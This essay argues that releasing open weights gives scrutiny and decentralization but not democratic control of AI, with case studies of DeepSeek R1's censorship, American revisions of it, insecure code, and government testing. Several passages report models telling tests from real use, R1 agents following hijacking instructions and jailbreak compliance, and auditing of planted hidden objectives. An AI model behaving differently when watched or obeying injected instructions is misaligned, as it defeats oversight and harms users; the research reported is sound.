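# Why releasing open weights does not amount to public oversight of AI

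## What open weights are, and what public oversight would require

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code that runs them, determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with suitable hardware can study, run and alter a downloaded copy without asking the developer. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months.

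Companies often describe releasing open weights as "democratizing AI". The phrase conflates three conditions: outsiders can examine a model (scrutiny), many independent parties control copies of it (decentralization), and the people it affects can make binding decisions about how it behaves (democratic control). Publishing weights provides a good deal of scrutiny and decentralization, but whether it provides any democratic control is disputed.

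### From the weights to the screen

Suppose a city housing office runs a tenant chatbot built on an open-weight model. A tenant tells it that the landlord wants the flat back by Friday, and asks whether that is legal.

The developer created the weights long before the question was asked, by running a training program over huge amounts of text. The program adjusted these billions of numbers a little at a time until the model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. More training then made the model more likely to give answers that human raters preferred. The developer posted the weights as a set of files. A contractor for the housing office downloaded them and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a few thousand letters that the office had sent to tenants. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction as much as the original training, and it produces a derivative model with the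 same structure and somewhat different weights.

When the question arrives, the serving software first puts a system prompt in front of it, a block of instructions from the operator that the tenant never sees. Here, the housing office asks for short answers based on city guidance. The software may also use a tool, such as a search of the city's website, and add the results to the text. A program called a tokenizer then splits all of this text into tokens and gives each one a number.

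The computer now uses the weights for the first time, combining them with the tokens layer after layer to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula then gives a token with score z a probability of exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. T is the "temperature", a setting that the operator chooses. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a 73 percent chance at T = 1 and an 88 percent chance at T = 0.5. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

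According to the finished draft, Friday is probably too soon under the city's rules. But the contractor set a filter to block anything that resembles legal advice before it reaches the screen, so the tenant reads only that the chatbot cannot help and that the office opens at nine.

A researcher who downloads the developer's published weights and enters the same question may well get a useful answer, and may report that the model handles eviction questions well. The report would be true of the model but not of the chatbot the tenant used. That chatbot is a deployed system, made up of the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and serving software. The deployer, here the housing office acting through its contractor, controls all of those parts, including a fine-tuned copy of the weights that nobody else has. Even a researcher with the right copy might not reproduce an answer exactly. *Designing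 reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* lists the tokenizer, configuration, inference software, hardware and sampling settings as other things an exact rerun may depend on.

### Open weights and open-source AI

Open-source AI is a stricter category than open weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, began a public process in 2022 to write a definition for AI and released the first version in October 2024 (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

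To support those freedoms, OSI requires three things: the parameters, including the weights; the complete code used to train and run the system; and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to publish the data itself, some of which they may have no right to share. But they must describe all of it, including where it came from and how they selected, labeled and filtered it, and list where others can get the parts that are available.

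Few prominent models meet this standard. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe OSI asks for. The ten criteria Mozilla prints beside the comparison come from OSI's older definition for ordinary software, so this was not a full test against the AI definition, but a model without a data recipe fails that definition regardless. OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, as an example of a fuller release. Ai2 released the training dataset and intermediate versions of the model along with the final weights. This let researchers insert new information into the training data and observe how the model memorized or forgot it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

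Some people think OSI draws the line in the wrong place. In the LessWrong thread *open weights open source*, one commenter argued that the preferred form for modifying a model is a copy of the weights plus code for training and inference, because training a similar model from scratch costs far more and is not modification. A reply compared weights to a compiled program, which does not become source code just because compiling it was expensive. The commenter's argument is reasonable for modification. Fine-tuning can change a model a great deal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily than from closed ones. The argument is much weaker for study. A person with the weights can find out what a model does with a given input, but cannot determine with any confidence which training texts led to that behavior or what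 the developer left out.

Being allowed to modify a model is also different from being able to. *When Openness Fails* (2025) uses Paris and colleagues' distinction between the properties of a release, the actions it makes possible and the effects people want from it. A license may let anyone modify a model while chip prices or export controls keep people from getting the computers they need. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 percent named high infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge, more than named any other. The housing office's tenants would presumably have more difficulty than these developers.

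### Scrutiny, decentralization and democratic control

Scrutiny is outsiders' ability to examine a model and report what they find. Imagine a bank that keeps its loan-scoring model on its own servers but lets university researchers test it, inspect the weights in a secure room and publish their results. The researchers report that the model marks down applicants from two postal districts. The bank changes nothing, and nobody has the power to make it. The model has been thoroughly scrutinized, but the bank still owns the only copy and the applicants have no say.

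Decentralization is the spread of control over models across many independent parties. For example, a vendor could sell a triage model to three hundred private clinics, giving each clinic the weights and the right to alter them, under a contract that forbids showing them to anyone else. Control would then be decentralized, but no outsider could examine any of the versions, and patients would have no influence over how a clinic ranks them.

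Democratic control is the affected public's ability to make binding decisions about AI, directly or through bodies it can hold to account. In a hypothetical case, a transit authority rents a closed chatbot from a single company, and riders complain that the chatbot never mentions the discount for disabled passengers. The elected council that oversees the authority votes to require the chatbot to mention it, the contract makes the vote enforceable, and the company changes the chatbot within a week. The council has this control even though nobody outside the company has access to the weights. But it has little idea why the chatbot left out the discount, which will make subtler faults harder to deal with. The bank's critics, by contrast, have insight into the model but little control over it.

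### What makes oversight public

Public oversight is supervision by a body that acts for the public, can obtain information, can require changes, and must itself answer to the public. Much of this definition follows from an account of accountability that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens developed for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

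Under this definition, an actor is not accountable if it is free to give any account it likes, or none, or if it addresses the general public and no particular forum. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences may be informal. Many ombudsmen obtain redress even though they cannot punish anyone, and audit offices expose waste that only a parliament can then act on.

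By this standard, publishing weights discloses an unusual amount, but to no particular forum. The release by itself does not oblige the developer to answer questions about the model. It does contribute something to accountability, because a researcher who finds a fault can pass judgment, and Bovens would count bad publicity as a consequence. But Bovens is explicit that transparency is a precondition for accountability and does not amount to it. Participation also falls short, because consultation gathers opinions before a decision, while justification, judgment and consequences come after it.

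Bovens's account needs some adjustment before it fits AI. He was writing about people and organizations that exercise public authority, but most AI developers are companies. A forum needs a statute or a contract to get the hold over them that a parliament automatically has over a minister. Accountability in Bovens's sense is also mainly retrospective, and a forum that judges a release only afterward can penalize it but cannot recall the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a developer issues a corrected version, nothing ensures that users will adopt it. Oversight of open weights therefore needs some authority before publication or authority over deployers later, and probably both.

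Requiring the overseer itself to answer to the public goes beyond Bovens's minimum. If a company appointed a panel of experts and agreed to obey its rulings, the panel could meet every part of the definition of a forum. This would still not be public oversight, because the people the model affects could not remove or overrule the panel.

### Democratizing what?

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratizing" AI. Democratizing use means making AI easier for many people to use. Democratizing development means helping a wider range of people contribute to designing and building it. Democratizing profits means spreading the money AI makes more widely. Democratizing governance means distributing influence over decisions about how AI is used, developed and shared, and by whom.

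Use, development and profits are all matters of access. Governance is different because a public can decide to restrict access, as publics do with some medicines. The paper's example is an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people would benefit from operating one, and the same tool can find new toxins. If a small group of authorized users ran it, the resulting medicines could still reach everyone. When these forms of democratization conflict, the paper holds that governance takes precedence, because "democratization" gets its moral appeal from the idea that the affected people would choose what is being democratized. On this view, if they would choose restriction, advocates of wide access should call it "broad accessibility" instead.

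In the companion essay *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, Seger applies this to Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the release as an alternative to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger finds this ironic because a single company had just decided for everyone that a technology with both harmful and useful applications should be available to all.

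A company that keeps its weights closed also decides alone, so the same complaint applies to it. The argument that governance should come first therefore supports a public process over either kind of unilateral choice, and does not particularly favor closed laboratories. But it offers little guidance to a developer in a place where no such process exists. Release also comes in degrees, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. These would give a public body more options than approving or refusing release.

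In their longer 2023 paper, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues find that open release contributes most to the development of AI and least to its governance, out of the four. People who can take part in building AI gain some influence over its direction, but the broader public gains little. They add that open-source communities are relatively homogeneous in income, culture, gender and geography, so giving power to them is not the same as giving it to communities in general. Their alternatives include citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, oversight boards with democratically selected members, and regulation by democratic governments. The capabilities and costs in the paper date from 2023, but this part of the argument does not depend on them.

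Another criticism concerns economic power. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) credit open AI with transparency, reusability and extensibility (the ability to build on top of an existing model), and accept that the most open systems allow some forms of oversight. After examining the data, labor, software frameworks and computing power that AI also requires, they find that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in the industry, and that talk of openness often makes it worse. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues describe one way this happens. Outside developers improve a released model, and the original company adds their improvements to its own products and hires from a pool of people who already know its tools. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, add that whoever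 controls a widely used framework such as PyTorch also shapes the field's default methods.

According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), about 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on the hosting platform Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. Where the developers of those models withhold data and code, their design decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on the models. Open release does seem to have shifted power from some developers to others, by helping newcomers take business from established American companies. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight.

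In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) doubts that broad public participation is the remedy. He argues that the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions more democratic. On this view, the tenant with the unhelpful chatbot needs a well-run housing office with a working complaints procedure much more than a vote on language models. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight skeptical arguments about democratizing AI, which they regard as initially plausible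 but mistaken. The two papers disagree about how democratic control of AI should be exercised. Himmelreich also wants decisions about AI to be democratic, and nothing in his position implies that a downloadable file can substitute for a responsive agency.

### Open access and a governed commons

The political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between open access and governed commons also helps explain what a bare release lacks. In 1968 Garrett Hardin had argued that shared resources are doomed. On an open pasture, each herder gets the full benefit of one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so everyone overgrazes. Ostrom showed that Hardin had described open access, a situation with no rules. Many fisheries, irrigation systems and alpine pastures are governed commons, which belong to defined communities that make and enforce their own rules. Some have lasted for centuries.

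Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's eight design principles to AI, model weights included. In a durable commons:

- the resource and its community have clear boundaries;
- the rules suit local conditions and tie taking to contributing;
- most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them;
- monitors answer to the users, or are the users;
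- penalties grow with the seriousness of the offense;
- members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply;
- outside authorities respect the community's right to organize;
- larger systems consist of smaller ones in nested layers.

A developer who only posts weights has created open access. Downloading them does not make users members of any group, and users have no procedure for changing the rules. Often the only rules are in an acceptable use policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, which binds users only if it is part of an enforceable license or contract. Penalties are also hard to apply. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes hosting platforms as the place where oversight happens in practice, but acknowledges that use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload altered versions of a model.

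The comparison with pasture has limits because files, unlike grass, do not run out. Garrido-Merchán locates the scarcity in the work around the model, such as hosting, documentation and defending licenses. A bigger difference for oversight is that Ostrom's herders and fishers governed a resource they used, while many of the people a model affects do not use it themselves. A well-organized commons of developers could satisfy most of Ostrom's eight principles and still leave out the tenant. Open weights and a governed commons are nevertheless compatible. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand volunteer researchers with French public funding, produced the open model BLOOM in 2022.

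### The case for openness as the main route

Defenders of open weights can accept much of this and still hold that openness comes first. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has published the view that concentrated power is a fundamental risk of AI, and that only measures to decentralize and democratize access can mitigate it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats transparency as a governance mechanism in its own right. It says that public weights let outsiders find bias and security flaws sooner, that wide review makes evaluations more credible, and that auditors get evidence they can verify. It adds that these benefits depend on someone having the skill and coordination to act on the findings.

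The argument for open weights is strong. A regulator that depends on a company for its facts is poorly placed to question it, but a regulator, court expert or newspaper with a copy of the weights can test the company's claims without its permission. Customers also gain bargaining power, because a city that dislikes a vendor's terms can run the model elsewhere. Open weights reach people whom no relevant legislature represents. Mostaque made this point when he said that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. Public bodies can be slow, beholden to industry or hostile to their own citizens, and a government cannot easily take back a model that thousands of people already hold. Open-source software is a precedent, and even Seger, Dreksler and colleagues grant that the Linux kernel gave people competitive alternatives to Windows and macOS.

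Much of the disagreement is about whether leaving a system is an adequate substitute for changing it. For a developer or a city, it often is. But the tenant could download the model and get a good answer about evictions, and the housing office's chatbot would still refuse to give one to anybody else. If the office used the model to rank housing applications, a private copy would not help the tenant.

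It is also uncertain whether oversight needs public weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues describe ways to give auditors and researchers deep access to closed models, but they warn that developers may choose friendly assessors unless governments step in. Advocates of open weights have roughly the same fear. Smith, Patel and colleagues brought people from several sectors together to plan for responsible openness, and one tension that emerged was whether openness is sufficient or depends on governance and use.

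### Four questions

Four questions keep the conditions apart in any particular case.

1. **Who can inspect the model?** This is the test of scrutiny. The answer may differ for the published weights, the training data and the version that a deployer actually runs.
2. **Who can change a copy?** This is the test of decentralization, and it takes in hardware, money and skill as well as the license.
3. **Who decides how the deployed system behaves?** Whoever writes the system prompt, sets the filters and chooses the version of the model has this power, and it may not be the developer.
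4. **Can affected people who never download anything get that behavior changed?** This is the test of democratic control. A yes requires a body that can hear them, question the deployer or developer, and compel a change, and that must itself answer to the public.

Anyone can inspect the housing chatbot's published weights, and anyone with the hardware can alter a copy of them, but only the contractor can inspect the fine-tuned version. The housing office and its contractor decide what the chatbot shows the tenant. To get the filter changed, the tenant must rely on the office's complaints procedure, the city council and the courts, just as if the weights were secret.

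## DeepSeek R1: outsiders study and revise a censored model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and let anyone download its 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also published smaller "distilled" versions, which are existing models trained further on R1's responses. It offered R1 itself through an app and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to DeepSeek's servers.

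R1 rivaled the best American reasoning models on several benchmarks, but users soon noticed that it would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have said for certain from the app alone whether the company was filtering the model's answers or had trained the model not to answer. Because the weights were public, researchers could run R1 on their own machines and see whether it still avoided the topic.

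### In the app and in the weights

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on DeepSeek's servers monitor users' prompts and the model's answers in the official app, and interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. The API had a similar block. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that sent the API 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, in February and March 2025. For some of them, the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

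The downloaded model does not include these filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the censorship that remains. They first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals, because a question about China can also be dangerous. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of an existing collection of 1,156 China-related prompts, so they built their own. They took topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, generated some questions with GPT-4o, and drew most of the rest from Reddit and Twitter. They removed any prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 English prompts that R1 alone censored.

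Refusals made up only 2.7 percent of R1's responses to these prompts. The other 97.3 percent were stock answers favorable to China. When the researchers asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1's answer was that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. Both kinds of response lacked the reasoning that R1 normally writes out. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, but missing reasoning did not reliably indicate a refusal. In a balanced sample of refusals and ordinary answers, only about 60 percent of the responses without reasoning were refusals.

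Because Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that R1 censored, their collection cannot show how often R1 censors. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, gives refusal rates for 145 political questions in Chinese. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 percent of them. Among other Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No Llama or GPT model refused more than 2.8 percent, and GPT-4o refused none.

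These figures probably understate the difference, because a model can avoid a question without refusing it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that 23 percent of their answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, such as advice to go through official channels, compared with 2 percent in English.

### The Chinese rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The authorities have real power to supervise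 AI services, but this is not public oversight because the authorities do not answer to the people who use the models, especially those outside China.

The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes research and applications that do not serve that public, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports finding no provision specifically about publishing weights. DeepSeek published censored weights anyway, probably because it also had to offer the model in China and had little reason to train a second one for users elsewhere.

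Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Chinese officials do not much fear dissidents with downloaded models, which may be one reason the government tolerates open releases. The models have some political censorship built into their weights, the most capable ones need very expensive hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large audience in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Webster adds that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights if it wanted to.

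The stock answers about Taiwan also reflect a policy older than the AI rules. After the Tiananmen massacre, the Chinese state adopted "information guidance", a strategy of promoting preferred accounts as well as suppressing unwanted ones. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) finds this strategy in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, which give positive information about almost anything related to China.

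Some of this may be unintentional. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models from several countries hundreds of political questions. Most of them, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, although the difference was much larger in Chinese models. American developers do not train their models to satisfy Chinese regulators, so part of the lean presumably comes from the Chinese-language text that all these models learn from.

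### Two American revisions

Anyone who disliked R1's answers could alter a copy, and within a few months two American companies did. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, called its version R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity assembled experts who identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor, eWeek reported. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company then collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses, and trained the model on factual answers to such prompts. Perplexity did not disclose exactly where those answers came from.

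On the model's documentation page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". But the test described there used more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models as judges, to measure how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. A model could do well on it and still be wrong or one-sided. R1 1776 was more useful in the example eWeek gave, in which Perplexity's researchers asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1's answer restated China's claim to the island and contained no prediction, while R1 1776's answer covered the risk that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

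Microsoft released its version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. In *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) say that Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples covering blocked topics. Microsoft's team collected keywords and turned them into questions, which R1 and Microsoft's internal models answered. The team then tested the model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3 percent of them and R1 1776 to 99.1 percent. Microsoft says its version did 2.2 times as well as the original, which puts R1 at about 45 percent. Microsoft chose the topics, supplied the target answers and also used an internal language model to score the quality of each test answer from 0 to 4.

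Microsoft also added restrictions. Its training data included 110,000 examples meant to make the model safer. When the team asked for the lyrics of "Piano Man", MAI-DS-R1 refused on copyright grounds, while the original R1 and R1 1776 had both tried to provide them. Many people would prefer Microsoft's choices, but they had no more say in those than in DeepSeek's.

It is unclear how thoroughly such revisions work. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI released an altered Qwen model and reported that censored answers had fallen from 98 to 4 out of 113 sensitive questions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that no third party had replicated the result. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official narratives. Ozerov found that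 some revised Qwen models lean less toward Beijing, but that the original lean can still show through. However, Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported on a laboratory that trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit the censorship. The laboratory's study covered only one pair of models and did not establish why. Refusals are easier to count than a slant, and they also seem easier to remove.

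None of this changed what DeepSeek offered its own users. Its app uses DeepSeek's own weights and filters, which Perplexity and Microsoft don't control. DeepSeek's later update, R1-0528, was the most censored Chinese model that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested by December 2025. In Ozerov's October 2026 tests, DeepSeek's latest model still often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

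Most people could use a revised version only while someone hosted it. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no provider had served the model through that marketplace since December 12, 2025.

### What the weights add to asking questions

Because researchers could control the test conditions with access to the weights, they knew that no outside filter was changing the answers and that DeepSeek could not alter or withdraw the model partway through. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that outsiders cannot distinguish a closed model's own behavior from the effects of filtering. Access to the weights also let researchers measure things that the app does not display. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* compared the scores that R1 gave to "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of a reply, which indicates how close it came to refusing even when it went on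 to answer.

The weights do not contain a readable list of forbidden topics. Naseh and colleagues showed that the downloaded model censors, but they could say only that choices during training or alignment had "likely" shaped this behavior. To learn more, they would have needed DeepSeek's instructions to its staff, its training examples and its records of what changed between versions. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek's disclosures about V3, the model underlying R1, do not make clear which data the company itself crawled from the web and which it took from existing datasets.

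Finding behavior that nobody suspects is harder still. Researchers can measure how well auditors do this by planting a behavior in a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it gave four teams different kinds of access to a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. An AI investigator questions each model over several turns and then guesses its hidden behavior. The investigator sometimes has "black-box" tools, which work only through prompts and answers, and sometimes "white-box" tools, which examine the model's internal workings and need the weights.

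The investigator succeeted most often with black-box tools that organized its questioning. This is evidence against the view that auditors need the weights above all, but it is not conclusive, because the investigator knew there was something to find, and a planted behavior may be easier to draw out than one that arose by accident. Questioning is also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Ozerov saw signs of this when he required yes-or-no answers to political questions, because the models then reasoned much more about which response the tester expected.

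The greatest advantage of published weights may be that nobody needs permission to study the model. Even if asking a model questions turns out to be enough to study it, the developer of a closed model decides who may ask them.

### Insecure code for the wrong customers

In November 2025, ten months after R1's release, the security company CrowdStrike reported a flaw in the model. Earlier researchers had mostly asked R1 political questions or tried to get around its safety rules. CrowdStrike instead asked it to write software, and varied a phrase in the system prompt about who the software was for, which was irrelevant to the task.

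The study combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the phrase and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. The researchers ran the full R1 directly, without DeepSeek's app or API. With no sensitive phrase, 19 percent of the code had serious vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did, a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". A language model graded the code. On 85 samples that a person had also graded, it was 91 percent accurate in judging whether the code was vulnerable.

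R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan and then refused in one line. Naseh and colleagues had found censored answers with no reasoning, so R1 apparently censors in more than one way.

In a separate test, the researchers asked for a complete website with several sensitive features, including a connection to Uyghurs. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

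CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have attached negative associations to words such as "Uyghurs", and that these affected unrelated work, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. In October 2026, the company Hirundo did a similar study of Qwen3-Coder and found that 70 percent of the web apps the model wrote for an American defense contractor were exploitable, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese one. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* explains that Hirundo tested a single task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial, and has released a corrected version of the model.

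Anyone with the hardware could have run CrowdStrike's test on the day R1 came out. Publishing the weights made the discovery possible, but it did not make anyone responsible for testing the model. Before CrowdStrike ran its test, companies and individuals had been downloading R1 and writing code with it.

### Testing without the developer's consent

Published weights are most valuable to a public agency when the developer does not want to cooperate. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. It has no authority over DeepSeek and cannot inspect its offices in China, but it can download the model like anyone else.

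CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, shows how much having the weights helps evaluators. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, without ever contacting the developers' APIs. It used API services to test the closed American models, and to measure their full capabilities it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, the weights were not yet out, so it had to use whatever hosting was available. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI wrote that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selective set of tests.

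In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

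An agency with its own copy of a model can also check the developer's claims about it. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro, released in 2026, showed it about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that were not public, and estimated the gap at about eight months.

CAISI is not neutral, however. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Open weights offer some protection against bias, because skeptics in other countries can rerun the tests that use public benchmarks, though they have to take the results from private benchmarks on trust. Small agencies outside the United States can also examine these models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according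 to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

### What an agency can do with its findings

CAISI can publish its findings, but it cannot order DeepSeek to change anything. Even publication depends on its superiors. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leadership hesitated.

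NIST can also issue voluntary guidelines, which sometimes become binding later. The Defense Department, for example, made NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information a condition of its contracts. The Commerce Department has stronger powers over foreign technology, which it used in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Just Security suggests that it could similarly bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. That would keep a model off American services, but it would not affect existing copies or change the answers DeepSeek's app gives.

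The companies that host models could act on the findings without being ordered to. Microsoft said it had tested R1 before offering it. But it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the evaluation to the customer.

Suppose a Uyghur association in Germany hires a contractor who uses R1 to build its website. The members who sign up have never downloaded a model and do not know that one wrote the code. If the site exposes their names, they can complain to the association or to a German data protection authority, which can act against whoever runs the site. But they cannot make DeepSeek correct the model, and CAISI is not accountable to them. Their safety depends on whether the contractor reads CrowdStrike's report and then tests the code or chooses another model, and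 on whether German law gives the contractor a reason to do so.

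## Llama 4 and Grok: the published model and the one people use

CrowdStrike's findings about R1 apply to anyone who runs the weights as DeepSeek published them. But most people use a model through a service, and the operator may have altered the model, as the housing office's contractor did, or substituted a different one.

### The Llama 4 that voters liked

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people compare their answers and vote for the best one. The Verge reported that the score put Maverick in second place, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

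The score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Researchers found in the fine print of Meta's documentation that this was not the model the public could download. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for conversation and that it experiments with many custom variants.

Within days, LMArena said in a statement, which Willison quoted on April 8, that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By April 12 that version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls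 behind in benchmark rankings* noted that the downloadable version trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had both been out for some time.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality because, as The Decoder points out, neighboring models often have very close scores. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads another by 20 points wins only about 53 percent of their contests. Still, a company that chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have downloaded a model that LMArena's users had not yet voted on.

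Open weights helped correct the error because LMArena could download the released Maverick from Hugging Face and rank it like any other model. LMArena could also penalize Meta because it controls its own leaderboard. No comparable body oversees the many companies that run Llama models for paying customers.

### How to test a host

Many users of open-weight models never download one. They send requests to a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and charges for the answers. A host can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights at lower precision) or by sending some requests to a smaller model. Users cannot detect this from a single answer, because a model's output is partly random, but they may be able to detect it from a large number of answers.

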